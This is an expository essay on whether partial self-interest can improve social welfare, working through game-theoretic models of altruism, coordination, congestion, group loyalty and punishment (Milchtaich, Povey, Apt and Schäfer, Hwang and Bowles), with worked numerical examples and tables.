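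Suppose each spouse can sell a treasure to buy the other a gift, as in "The Gift of the Magi". Selling costs the owner 2, and the gift is worth 6 to a spouse who still has the treasure it goes with and nothing to one who has sold it. The couple's total is 0 if neither sells, 4 if one does, and −4 if both do. An impartial couple wants exactly one of them to sell, but if they can't discuss it, neither knows which. There is an equilibrium in which each sells with a probability of one third. Both then sell one time in nine, as in the story, but the average total is 1.33, compared with 0 for a selfish couple. If each gives the other's welfare half the weight of their own, the average in the corresponding equilibrium is 0.74. At least with these numbers, concern for each other does more good than harm on average, even though it sometimes leads to the bad result in the story.

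In Corts's other case, two hikers have been bitten and have only one dose of antivenom. If both are selfish, they will reach for it, and one of them will probably survive. If each puts the other first, both may hold back until it is too late. Impartial hikers are in less danger, because either would take the dose if they saw that the other wasn't going to. They are most at risk when they have to decide without knowing what the other is doing.

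### Talking, customs and thinking as a group

Altruists can coordinate by talking. Either student can say "I'm going to study", and the other has every reason to believe it, because impartial people gain nothing by misleading each other. They don't need to talk if one can see the other start first. But Della and Jim couldn't talk without spoiling the surprise, and large groups may find it slow and expensive.

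Conventions can help where talking can't. If everyone knows that students study before exams, each student expects the others to study. A couple might take turns giving the expensive present. But conventions can also preserve a bad equilibrium. In a school where nobody studies, an impartial newcomer who understood the payoffs would not study either.

Regan proposed that altruists reason according to a cooperative form of utilitarianism, in which people should cooperate with whoever else is willing to and together bring about the best result they can, given what non-cooperators do. A student first asks whether the other is a cooperator. If so, they find the best joint plan, which is for both to study, and each carries out their part. If the other student isn't a cooperator and won't study, the first doesn't study either.

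People who reasoned like this would be certain to reach a total of 8 in the table above, and partial self-interest would lose its advantage. But Regan's method requires people to recognise other cooperators, which is difficult among strangers. Della and Jim would also still need a convention to settle which of them should sell, because the two best plans are equally good.

### When a little concern is worse than none

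Altruism can lower total welfare even without a coordination problem, when there is a single equilibrium and everyone knows what the others will do.

Suppose Nell can lend her power tools to her neighbour Omar, who is repairing his house. He can work by day or at night, when the noise would keep her awake. The table gives Nell's own welfare first and Omar's second.

| | Omar works by day | Omar works at night |
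|---|---|---|
| Nell keeps her tools | 4 and 4 | −1 and 2 |
| Nell lends her tools | 3 and 8 | −3 and 10 |

If both are selfish, Nell keeps her tools and Omar works by day, and their payoffs total 8. Once their altruism weight reaches 1/4, Nell lends Omar the tools, because he gains four times what she loses. But with power tools, Omar gains 2 by working at night while Nell loses 6, and he cares enough to work by day only once his weight reaches 1/3. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the total is 7, lower than if both were selfish. Above 1/3, Nell lends the tools and Omar works by day, so the total is 11.

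The total dips because Nell becomes willing to help at a lower weight than Omar needs before he will use her help considerately. If his threshold had been lower than hers, the total would never have fallen.

Corts gives an example of the same kind, with two people in different positions and no coordination problem. Total welfare falls from 80 when both are selfish to 72 when both have a weight of 1/3. Because of this danger, Stark warns that a society that gradually becomes more altruistic may get worse before it gets better. Milchtaich credits Stark (1989), in *Altruism and the Quality of Life*, with noticing that welfare can fall in this way even when everybody is in the same position.

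Nell and Omar lose a little over a narrow range of weights. Other neighbours would have dips at other weights, and people would also make gifts and give up pesticides where selfish people would not. A whole society would become worse off only if many of its dips came at about the same weight and together exceeded these gains.

Even then, a dip in welfare is an argument against stopping at partial concern for others. Nell and Omar do better when selfish than when they give each other's welfare a weight of 0.3, but they do best when they care more than that. A dip supports partial self-interest only if welfare peaks before it and people can't get past it to something better.

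### When everyone is in the same position

By Milchtaich's theorem, mentioned earlier, a gradual rise in altruism can't make people worse off in a symmetric game as long as the equilibrium remains stable. To test stability, he imagines people switching one after another from the equilibrium to some nearby choice. The equilibrium is stable if switching, on average, harms the person who switches.

In his example of two competing firms, each wants to produce more when the other does. Suppose each wants to produce 1 unit more than half the other's output. In equilibrium, both produce 2 units. If concern for the other firm's profits makes each want to produce 0.1 units less than before, whatever the other produces, both produce 1.8 units, the price rises, and both earn more.

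Now suppose each firm wants to produce one and a half times as much as the other, minus 1. The equilibrium is again 2. If concern again makes each want to produce 0.1 less, the new equilibrium is 2.2, so greater altruism goes with higher output and lower profits. But this equilibrium is unstable, and the firms would not move to it. Starting from 2, each would cut its output to 1.9, then to 1.75 in response to the other's cut, and so on. In Milchtaich's example, such a decline would take the firms towards the better equilibrium. Comparing unstable equilibria can therefore make altruism look harmful when more of it would actually help.

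The same reasoning applies to a public good for which each contribution makes the next more productive. Milchtaich shows that the equilibrium contribution then falls as altruism rises. That equilibrium is a tipping point, because people want to give more when contributions are above it and less when they are below it. When altruism lowers the tipping point, smaller initial contributions are enough to get everyone giving.

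Some equilibria are neither stable nor clearly unstable by Milchtaich's definition, and there altruism can do real harm. One of his examples is a version of rock–paper–scissors with these payoffs, where a draw gives both players 0:

- Rock beats scissors. The winner gets 3 and the loser gets −2.
- Scissors beat paper. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets −1.
- Paper beats rock. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −2.

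Selfish players mix all three moves and each get about 0.07 on average. The next table shows what happens as they care more about each other, assuming they all use the same mix.

| Altruism weight θ | Average own welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

When players give the other person's payoff a weight above 1/2, they won't play paper against rock, because they would gain 1 by winning and the other person would lose 2. They won't deliberately lose to rock by playing scissors until the weight reaches 2/3, when the other person's gain of 3 makes up for their own loss of 2. Between 1/2 and 2/3, everyone plays rock and every game is a draw. Players do better than if they were selfish only when the weight is more than about 0.71. Below 1/2, there is only one equilibrium, and Milchtaich shows that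 a population would settle there if its members gradually adopted the moves that best serve their aims. The losses are therefore differences between outcomes that such a population would reach.

The theorem settles even less when people's positions differ. Milchtaich extends it by assuming that each person is equally likely to have any role, but an equilibrium then has to pass a much stricter test of stability. He concludes that a complete theory of asymmetric games is not yet possible. The theorem also covers only gradual changes in behaviour, whereas Nell either lends her tools or keeps them. It therefore does not rule out the losses in her case or in Corts's.

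### Roads and shared bills

Computer scientists have studied similar questions about roads and networks. They often divide the total cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost. The price of anarchy is the highest value of this ratio in a class of situations. If it is 2, no equilibrium in that class has more than twice the lowest possible total cost.

Altruism improves this guarantee in ordinary traffic. Suppose many drivers can choose between a main road, which always takes an hour, and a short cut, which takes time in proportion to the share of drivers using it, up to an hour if everyone does. Selfish drivers all take the short cut, and the trip takes 60 minutes. If drivers give other people's time half the weight of their own, two thirds take the short cut and the average trip is about 47 minutes. Impartial drivers split evenly and average 45 minutes, the lowest average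 possible.

When firms share costs, concern for others can keep them all in a more expensive arrangement. Suppose ten small firms share an old mainframe computer that costs 3,000 a year, so each pays 300. They could all use a modern server that costs 200 a year in total. A selfish firm would leave and pay for the server alone, saving 100. The others would then have even more reason to follow, and soon each would pay 20. But the first firm to leave also raises the others' combined costs by 300. If its owner gives their costs more than 1/3 of the weight of its own, this outweighs the saving of 100, and the firm stays. If all ten owners care this much about the others, the firms can keep paying 3,000 a year indefinitely.

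In *Robust Price of Anarchy for Atomic Games with Altruistic Players*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues explain why altruism tends to improve the best equilibrium and worsen the worst. When people are stuck with a bad choice, the first to leave often makes things harder for those who remain, and altruists mind this more. Their concern can therefore preserve bad outcomes that selfish people would abandon, but it can also preserve good ones.

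The next table gives figures for several kinds of situation from *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) and *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013). In each row, 1 is the best possible result. Delays rise in proportion to use.

| Situation | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small drivers, worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
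| A few large road users, worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| A few large road users, best equilibrium | 1.58 | at most 1.33 | 1 |
| Ten people sharing costs, worst equilibrium | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Ten people sharing costs, best equilibrium | at most 2.93 | at most 1.96 | 1 |

Small drivers do well because none of them is large enough for the others to wait for. Milchtaich shows that if each extra car does more harm the fuller the road is, there is only one equilibrium when everyone is impartial, and it is the best outcome. Large users can get stuck in a worse outcome, depending partly on what choices they have. If every user picks a single route or machine from the same list, altruism helps large users too, and the worst ratio falls from 1.33 to 1 as θ rises to 1. Beyond that point, which represents equal concern, the ratio rises again, without limit as people approach complete selflessness.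 In another class of situations, where people lose some value by duplicating each other's work, the worst ratio is 2 whatever weight they give to others.

These figures describe the worst cases mathematicians can construct, which may be far from typical. Chen and colleagues know of no systematic study of which pattern is more common in real life. A meeting would also be enough for the ten firms to leave their mainframe. The guarantee can be worse when only some people are altruists. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) reports that when half the drivers are selfish and half are impartial, total delay can reach 1.5 times what it would be if all were selfish.

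Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019) offer a historical version of the mainframe problem in *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare*. They suggest that altruists who couldn't coordinate might never have started the industrial revolutions, since these made life worse before they made it better. This is speculation, but it points to a benefit of selfishness that is missing from the usual arguments. Someone who doesn't mind disrupting other people's lives may move everyone out of a bad equilibrium, though they may just as easily move everyone out of a good one.

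### Loyalty within a group

The discussion so far has assumed that people care about everyone else equally, but most people care more about their own family, firm or nation. Han and colleagues examine what happens when people value members of their own group as much as themselves and ignore everyone else.

Suppose Ann and Abe belong to one group and Bea and Bob to another, and each group has its own club. Ann and Abe each get 6 from their friendship if they are in the same club, and so do Bea and Bob. Ann and Bea would each get 10 from being in the same club, and so would Abe and Bob. The total is 24 when the groups are in separate clubs, and it would be 64 if all four joined one club.

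A selfish Ann would move to Bea's club, because she would gain 10 and lose 6. An impartial Ann would move too, because the total would rise by 8. But if Ann is loyal to her group, she counts Abe's loss of 6 along with her own and ignores what Bea would gain. She sees a gain of 10 and a loss of 12, so she stays, and the other three reason the same way. Selfish or impartial people could also get stuck in two clubs, but only with Ann and Bea in one and Abe and Bob in the other, where the total is 40.

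Han and colleagues find the same pattern in several settings. The table compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible result, so higher numbers are worse.

| Situation | Everyone selfish | Everyone impartial | Everyone loyal to a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two circles of friends | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dividing time between relationships, when each hour counts separately | 1 | 1 | 2 |
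| The same, when two people's efforts reinforce each other | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A few large road users | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

The second row arises because loyal members count benefits to each other but not to outsiders. If an hour with an outsider is worth 10 to each person and an hour with a fellow member is worth 6 to each, selfish and impartial people both spend it with the outsider. A loyal member compares 10 with 12 (6 + 6) and spends it within the group.

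Concern can be more uneven still, as when I care about my friends and they care about theirs. Bilò shows that the worst ratio for large road users is then 17/3, or about 5.7, as long as nobody cares about another person more than about themselves. If someone does, the ratio has no limit. If concern isn't mutual, people's choices may never settle, because each change gives somebody else a reason to change. Clare loves her child more than a stranger and perhaps more than herself, so mathematicians can guarantee little about cases like hers. This suggests that a network of strong private loyalties is a poor substitute for weaker concern spread evenly, though it doesn't show that her love does more harm than good.

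The problem can also arise when people act in groups. Chen and colleagues cite work on road networks in which total congestion can be worse when groups minimise their combined delay than when everyone acts alone.

The most familiar case is a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. When Milchtaich's two firms value each other's profits as much as their own, they act as a single monopolist. He counts this as a gain because he measures only the firms' profits and leaves out the loss to customers.

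For example, suppose two firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If a pound does everyone equal good, total welfare is the firms' profits plus what customers gain by paying less than they were willing to.

| Altruism weight θ | Total if the firms care only about each other | Total if they also care about their customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 69.1 |
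| 1 | 54 | 72 |

Concern for others can do good or harm, depending on whom it includes. Owners who care only about each other restrict output, and total welfare falls steadily, but if they also care about customers, they produce more and it rises steadily.

The economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill argued in 1988 that wage bargaining shows a similar pattern. A union in one firm can't raise wages much, because the firm would lose customers to its competitors. An industry-wide union can, because all the competitors have to pay the same wages and the cost falls mainly on people outside the industry who buy its products. A national union includes most of those people among its members, so it also has reason to hold back. Calmfors and Driffill therefore expected unemployment to be highest with industry-wide bargaining. Later studies found only mixed support for this.

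Their argument concerns self-interested groups of different sizes, but it adds to Stark's warning. People can become more altruistic by caring more or by caring about more people, and either change can make things worse before it makes them better. A worker who starts to care about everyone in the industry may do more harm than one who cares only about a few colleagues.

### How much altruism is enough?

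Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how much people need to care about each other before the best outcome becomes an equilibrium. They add a multiple α of everyone's total payoff to each person's own payoff, and call the smallest α that works the selfishness level. Since the total includes the person's own payoff, that payoff gets a weight of 1 + α and everyone else's gets α, so

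θ = α / (1 + α).

To find the level, we start from the best outcome and consider every way somebody could gain by departing from it. We divide each gain by the resulting fall in the total, and the largest ratio is the level. If several outcomes tie for best, we use the one that gives the lowest level. In Anil and Bala's case, a farmer who switches back to the pesticide gains 1 and lowers the total by 1, so the level is 1 and the altruism weight they need is 1/2, as we found earlier.

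Converted into altruism weights, Apt and Schäfer's results show how much the answer varies.

| Situation | Altruism weight needed |
|---|---|
| Four people pay into a fund that doubles the money and shares it equally | 0.33 |
| The same with 100 people | 0.49 |
| Traveller's dilemma with a bonus of 2 | 0.33 |
| Traveller's dilemma with a bonus of 50 | 0.96 |
| Sharing costs, when the dearest facility costs four times as much as the cheapest | up to 0.5 |
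| Two firms maximising their joint profits | 1 |
| Overuse of a common resource | 1 |

In the traveller's dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a value of up to 100. It pays both owners the lower figure. If the figures differ, it also gives a bonus to the owner who named the lower one and takes the same amount from the other. Together, the owners do best if both say 100, but each is tempted to say 99. With a bonus of 50, an owner who says 99 while the other says 100 gains 49 and lowers the total by only 2, so each needs to be almost impartial to resist.

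Even when the best outcome requires a weight of 1, falling short of that weight may do very little harm. The requirement arises when people can depart from the best outcome by a tiny amount, which brings them a small gain and barely reduces the total. For example, no weight below 1 makes the ten people who shared their output put in the best amount of effort, but at 0.9 they come within 1 percent of the highest possible welfare.

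Apt and Schäfer also prove that if the best outcome is an equilibrium at some weight, it is one at every higher weight up to 1, or equal concern. If people have a finite number of options and there is a single best outcome, it becomes an equilibrium at some weight below 1, so people who are close enough to impartial have it available to them too. This partly answers the earlier worry that welfare might fall as people approach impartiality and recover only when they reach it exactly. If a bad outcome is an equilibrium at every weight just below 1, it is also one at 1, so perfect impartiality wouldn't rule it out.

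The selfishness level shows only when the best outcome becomes possible. In Corts's exam it is zero, because selfish students already study, and it does not reveal the second equilibrium that appears at a weight of 1/2. Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter measure that would require every equilibrium to be the best outcome, but decided that it is not always informative. In the exam, no weight from 1/2 up to equal concern would meet that requirement.

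## Do rules and punishments work better on partly selfish people?

In most of the examples so far, nobody could punish anyone for a bad choice. Real societies jail, fine and shun people who harm others. Punishment works only if somebody is willing to hurt the offender and the offender minds being hurt. People who care about everyone may hesitate to punish, and may mind being punished less. A society might then need some self-interest to keep order. This is the most direct argument for an interior peak, and Povey makes the argument precise in his paper on punishment.

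### An island of beer drinkers

He imagines people on a desert island, each drinking beer in their own back garden. One at a time, they finish a bottle and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle does the neighbour 1 unit of harm and spares the thrower the walk, a benefit of π. The value of π varies at random between 0 and 1, and everyone can see it. Since the benefit never exceeds the harm, total welfare is highest when nobody throws.

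Without consequences, someone with an altruism weight of θ would throw litter whenever π was greater than θ, because they count the neighbour's loss of 1 as θ. More altruism would then always mean less litter.

But the islanders can threaten that, after an offence, everyone who finishes a beer will throw the bottle into the offender's garden, and anyone who refuses will become the new target. If the threat is strong enough, nobody throws a bottle in the first place, and the islanders never have to carry out the threat.

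The threat of punishment is stronger when people are more patient. The discount factor δ (0 ≤ δ < 1) is how much a unit of welfare next turn counts for, relative to a unit now. At δ = 0.45, a unit next turn counts as 0.45, a unit the turn after that as about 0.20, and so on. Losing one unit every turn from the next one on, forever, is then as bad as losing δ/(1 − δ), or about 0.82 units, now. A low δ can also describe a society that takes a long time to catch offenders.

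Altruism changes this arrangement in three ways:

- Altruists are less tempted to throw bottles at innocent neighbours (the temptation effect).
- They are less willing to throw bottles at offenders (the willingness effect).
- As offenders, they mind the punishment less, because each bottle that lands in their garden has saved somebody a walk (the severity effect).

A fine has the same weakness as the bottles if the state spends the money on other people, since an altruistic offender is glad that they benefit. The state could burn the money instead, but that would be a waste.

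### When is the threat strong enough?

The hardest bottle to deter belongs to someone with the longest possible walk. Throwing it gains them 1 and costs a neighbour 1, so the temptation is 1 − θ. From then on, a bottle lands in their garden whenever the person finishing a beer has a walk longer than some trigger length ψ. Each bottle costs the offender 1, minus the θπ at which they value the walk it saved. If all lengths of walk are equally likely, the island can stay free of litter when

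κ = δ/(1 − δ) × [(1 − ψ) − θ(1 − ψ²)/2] − (1 − θ)

is at least 0. The part before the last minus sign is what the offender loses through punishment.

The trigger length depends on how squeamish the punishers are. An altruist with a short walk would rather not throw a bottle at anyone, but refusing would make them the target. If θ is no greater than δ, the fear of becoming the target always wins and ψ is 0. Otherwise

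ψ = (θ − m)/(1 − m), where m = (1 − θ)δ/(1 − δ).

These are the results when δ is 0.45.

| Altruism weight θ | Punishers throw if their walk is longer than | Temptation | Loss through punishment | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.65 | +0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 1 (never) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selfish islanders punish at every opportunity, but they are too tempted for this to deter them. At a weight of 0.42, people still punish every time, and the temptation has shrunk by more than the punishment has. At 0.8, the temptation is small, but the threat of punishment is almost gone. Impartial people can't be threatened at all, but they are never tempted. With this much patience, the island can stay clean at weights from about 0.31 to 0.50, and at exactly 1.

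The willingness effect causes most of the trouble at high weights. If islanders with a weight of 0.8 could rely on one another to punish every offence, an offender would lose 0.49, far more than the temptation of 0.20. Every weight from 0.31 to 1 would then keep the island free of offences, and too much altruism would no longer be a problem. The argument is therefore strongest where punishment depends on the feelings of the people who carry it out, as it does among neighbours and relatives. It is much weaker for speed cameras and automatic fines.

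### Why 0.42 is "best"

Povey asks which weight we should choose for a society if we didn't know how patient its members would be. For each weight, the formulas give the lowest δ at which the island can stay clean.

| Altruism weight θ | Lowest δ that keeps the island clean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 |

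His best weight is 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42, because it works for the widest range of δ. If some lengths of walk are more likely than others, the best weight changes, but he proves it is always at least 0.38 and below 1. He also considers more elaborate punishments that start harshly and then ease off, which encourages people to go through with the harsh part. Even with these punishments, a clean island is impossible at weights close enough to 1, however patient the islanders are.

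Impartial people keep the island clean whatever δ is, as the last row of the table shows. This doesn't contradict Povey, because his definition of the best weight excludes theirs. A weight counts as best only if it still works after a very small change, and when the weight falls from 1 to 0.99, people no longer keep the island clean unless they are extremely patient. This requirement is sensible if nobody can be perfectly impartial, but under it even an island with a little litter counts as a failure.

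The first row shows that selfish people keep the island clean once δ reaches one half. Povey's theorem about selfish people assumes a δ above 2/3, which is sufficient but higher than necessary. If δ is 0.65, every weight from 0 to about 0.8 keeps the island clean, so partial altruism has no advantage over selfishness. The only range of δ in which moderate altruists succeed but both selfish people and stronger altruists short of full impartiality fail is about 0.42 to 0.50.

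### How much litter would there be?

Even a threat too weak to prevent all bottle-throwing prevents most of it. When κ is negative, the islanders throw a bottle only if their walk is longer than 1 + κ. At a weight of 0.8 and a δ of 0.45, this threshold is about 0.86, so they throw 14 percent of their bottles.

| Altruism weight θ | Bottles thrown | Average welfare lost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.017 |
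| 0.42 | none | 0 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.004 |
| 1 | none | 0 |

If everyone threw every bottle, the loss would be 0.5 per turn, so all these societies come close to the best possible result. Among weights above 0.42, the loss is largest at about 0.72, where it is 0.012, still less than among selfish people. Altruists lose so little because they throw a bottle only when doing so benefits them nearly as much as it harms the neighbour. Even with no threat, people with a weight of 0.9 would lose only 0.005 per turn.

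Povey describes the damage from too much altruism as significant. In his formulas, welfare falls and then recovers as altruism increases, but the recovery is gradual, so people don't have to be exactly impartial to benefit from it. He also proves that if no weight below 1 can keep the island clean, welfare is highest as θ approaches 1. So in his model, very impatient people do best with as much altruism as possible.

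The model leaves out forgiveness, which could make matters worse for altruists. The punishment never ends, although everyone could agree to stop it. In an earlier version of the paper, *The socially optimal level of altruism* (2011), Povey notes that the community would often gain by letting "bygones be bygones", but assumes that it resists doing so. Selfish bystanders have no reason to call off a punishment that doesn't affect them, but anyone with a positive altruism weight would want it to stop. This wish would undermine threats at a weight of 0.42 as well as at 0.8.

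Povey uses his island example to suggest that relying heavily on punishment may be the best policy, not just a remedy for people's lack of altruism. He also warns that utopian attempts to remake human nature could upset the institutions that keep order. In the examples about work, pay could only make up for selfishness, but here a moderate amount of self-interest is useful because it makes threats credible. With these numbers, though, the benefit is small and depends on δ being in a narrow range, so the example only weakly supports his warning.

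### Threats from a "softy"

Bernheim and Stark considered people who deal with each other repeatedly and can stop cooperating with someone who lets them down. They doubted that altruists would punish people for breaking agreements, and wrote that an altruist may look like a "softy" whose threats nobody takes seriously.

Suppose two neighbours can each do the other two favours every month. The small favour is the gift from the first example, where the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. With the large favour, the giver loses 4 and the other gains 4.5. If either cheats, both go back to doing only what they would do without any threat. We set δ at 0.7, so all future months together count 2.33 times as much as one month.

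Selfish neighbours would do neither favour without a threat. Cheating saves 5 now but ends an exchange worth 2.5 a month, a total loss of 5.83, so they keep doing both. Neighbours with a weight of 0.4 would do the small favour anyway, so neither can credibly threaten to stop it. Someone who withholds the large favour gains 4 − 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.2 now and loses only the future exchange of large favours, which they value at 0.7 a month, or 1.63 in total. Both neighbours therefore stop doing the large favour, and each gets 2 a month instead of 2.5.

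This happens at weights from 1/3 up to 1/2, where kindness has weakened the threat but not yet replaced it. It is another case of the dip that Stark warned about. From 1/2 onwards, the temptation is small enough for the remaining threat to work, and each neighbour gets 2.5 again. In this example, partial self-interest does no better than equal concern or complete selfishness. According to Povey, Bernheim and Stark also showed that the outcome of a repeated game approaches the best possible as altruism becomes perfect.

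Alger and Weibull agree that altruism may make cooperation harder to sustain in games that repeat without end. But people who are known to be decent may have an advantage in making promises. Ellingsen and Johannesson, in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, studied investors who have to spend money first, after which a trading partner can take advantage of them. In their experiment, both the investors' threats and the partners' promises reduced this problem, and the promises were more credible. In the model they then built, fair-minded people find it harder to make credible threats to punish unfairness, but easier to make credible promises to behave fairly. Such people may therefore need fewer threats.

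### When kindness cools anger

Povey's islanders punish because it saves them a walk or because they fear becoming the next target. Hwang and Bowles's *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (2012) assumes instead that people punish out of anger at those who don't do their share.

In their model, each member of a group chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which lowers their own payoff by e²/2. Each unit of effort benefits all members equally. Members then see what everyone did and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. How much they value another member's payoff depends on a fixed amount of altruism, a, and on how strongly they feel about who contributes, λ. They value a full contributor's payoff at a + λ and the payoff of someone who contributes nothing at a − λ. They punish members whose payoffs they value negatively.

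Suppose a group has 20 members, each unit of effort brings every member 0.1, and λ is 0.1. Hwang and Bowles weight the average payoff of the other members by a, so the altruism weight θ for each other person is a/19.

| Altruism a | Altruism weight θ | Effort of each | Own welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.296 | 0.507 |
| 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.300 | 0.555 |
| 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
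| 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.194 | 0.369 |

At first, effort rises slightly with altruism. Between altruism levels of 0.04 and 0.08, members do just enough to escape punishment, and that amount falls as everyone becomes kinder. At 0.08, they do only as much as selfish people would without punishment. Above that level, nobody punishes, and effort rises again because members care about how their work benefits the others.

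Hwang and Bowles prove that greater altruism reduces effort over a wider range of altruism levels when people feel more strongly about free riders, who benefit without contributing. They also find that greater altruism can reduce effort when some members are entirely selfish and never punish.

Their result shows that small increases in kindness can lower welfare, but it isn't evidence that welfare peaks below equal concern. They only consider values of a below 1, and equal concern in a group of 20 would be a = 19. If their formula still holds at higher values, everyone makes the full effort once θ reaches about 0.47, and each member's welfare is then 1.5. In this example, the peak and the fall after it both occur at weights so low that most people would call them selfish.

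Self-interest also doesn't sustain cooperation in the model. Members with neither altruism nor anger never punish others at a loss to themselves, and their effort is only 0.1.

Hwang and Bowles mention several possible solutions to this problem. People who care about the victims might become angrier with those who let the victims down. Punishers who want to change a free rider's behaviour, and not just to retaliate, might punish more if they cared more about the group. Groups could also reward contributors, since altruists would have no reason to avoid giving rewards. If few people can be altruistic or quick to punish, it may help if the altruists and the punishers are different people.

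### Why people pay to punish

In the usual experiment on cooperation, each member of a small group can keep some money or put it into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and shares it equally, so each contribution benefits the group, but the contributor gets back less than they put in. Povey reports that people in small groups usually contribute 40 to 60 percent of the amount that would be best for the group, and that contributions tend to fall when the same people play again. They cooperate much more if they can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

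In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter observe that people hate being the "sucker" who contributes while others don't, and suggest that such people may punish free riders even when it costs them money. Carpenter, Matthews and Ong'ong'a (2004), in *Why Punish?*, call this a "seemingly incredible" threat, since a selfish person would have no reason to pay for punishment that brought no later benefit. On Povey's island, by contrast, people who punish benefit from it themselves, because it saves them a walk.

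People also give up money to punish others in the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A selfish person would accept even a penny. But proposers usually offer 30 to 40 percent, and people often refuse offers below 20 percent, giving up their own share to deny the proposer a larger one.

Two experiments that Hwang and Bowles describe help separate anger from self-interest and concern for the group. In one, by Armin Falk and colleagues, people played only once, so they couldn't gain by teaching anyone a lesson. Punishing also cost as much as it took from the other person, so nobody could use it to come out ahead. Sixty percent of those who had cooperated still punished people who hadn't. In the other, Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak told free riders about their punishment only after the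 experiment, when it could no longer improve their behaviour. People punished them anyway, and Fudenberg and Pathak concluded that "agents enjoy punishment", partly out of anger and a desire for revenge.

These results show that many people will punish when neither they nor the group can expect to benefit. People may also have other motives when punishment can change behavior.

Some direct evidence also suggests that altruists punish less. Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues found that American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. In Russia, Simon Gächter and Benedikt Herrmann found that people who contributed more punished low contributors less, after controlling for how much everyone had contributed and for many personal characteristics. The American effect is small, though. If it is typical, people would keep most of their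 willingness to punish after a moderate rise in altruism.

People who punish out of anger may still serve their own long-run interests without meaning to. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) models people who belong to several overlapping groups. In the model, a tendency to punish can evolve because it benefits the punishers, even in fairly large groups. This would explain where the anger comes from, but it doesn't make punishers selfish in the sense that matters here, because someone who accepts a loss to hurt a free rider is giving that person's welfare a negative weight, not just a low one.

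Anger can also lead people to punish those who cooperate, which is called antisocial punishment. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, report that researchers have found it in every present-day culture they have studied. In their model, antisocial punishment can stop cooperation from evolving. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* suggests that people are less likely to punish cooperators in their own group, and that whom they count as a member may depend on social and economic conditions.

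Everyone on Povey's island agrees who deserves the next bottle. When people disagree, less altruistic people's willingness to punish becomes a danger as well as an advantage. Hwang and Bowles point out that punishment can do more harm than the extra cooperation does good, particularly if the people punished take revenge. Concern for others could reduce that harm by making people slower to retaliate, a benefit that neither model includes.

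### Could punishment stop altruism from spreading?

The models above treat people's altruism as fixed, but punishment may change it, as Bowles argued about fines. In *Economic incentives and social preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that such effects are common, though incentives and concern for others can also reinforce each other. Over many generations, punishment may also affect which attitudes survive.

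Selfish people tend to do better than the altruists in their own group, but groups with many altruists may do better than other groups. Altruism can therefore survive if the advantage to the group is large enough, a process called group selection. Povey (2014) argues in *Punishment and the potency of group selection* that punishment weakens this process.

He uses a three-person version of the island game. Two of them, in random order, get a chance to harm someone, and the third is a bystander. Suppose harming someone raises the offender's payoff by 0.1 and lowers the victim's by 1. The person who moves second can harm either the first person or the bystander.

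If both movers are selfish, the second threatens to harm the first if the first misbehaves, and otherwise harms the bystander. The threat deters the first mover, so only one act of harm takes place and total welfare is −0.9. If only one mover is selfish, there is still one act of harm, and the total is again −0.9. A selfish second mover harms the bystander, while a selfish first mover harms the altruist, who won't retaliate. The total rises to 0 only if both are altruists.

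Without the threat, two selfish people would each do harm, so replacing either with an altruist would help. With the threat, replacing only one of them adds nothing to the total. Groups with a few altruists then have less of an advantage over groups with none, and Povey finds that less altruism evolves as a result.

Hwang and Bowles describe another way this can go wrong. In a group where most people cooperate and punish free riders, pure altruists benefit from the cooperation without the burden of punishing, so they gradually replace the punishers. Free riders can then exploit the altruists and take over.

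A society that relies on punishment may therefore end up with partly selfish members even if more altruistic members would be better off. In his doctoral thesis, *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, Povey (2012) finds that punishment has an ambiguous effect on welfare because it makes selfish people behave better but leaves fewer altruists.

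## Does it matter whether everyone is partly selfish or only some people are selfish?

A society can be half altruistic because every member has an altruism weight of one half, or because half the members are impartial and the other half are selfish. An interior peak, as defined at the start, concerns the first kind of society. Several results that seem to favour some selfishness come from the second kind, where the question is how many members should be altruists. Dubey and Tauman also studied people of different types, but they asked which type a person should choose, not which mixture would be best for everyone.

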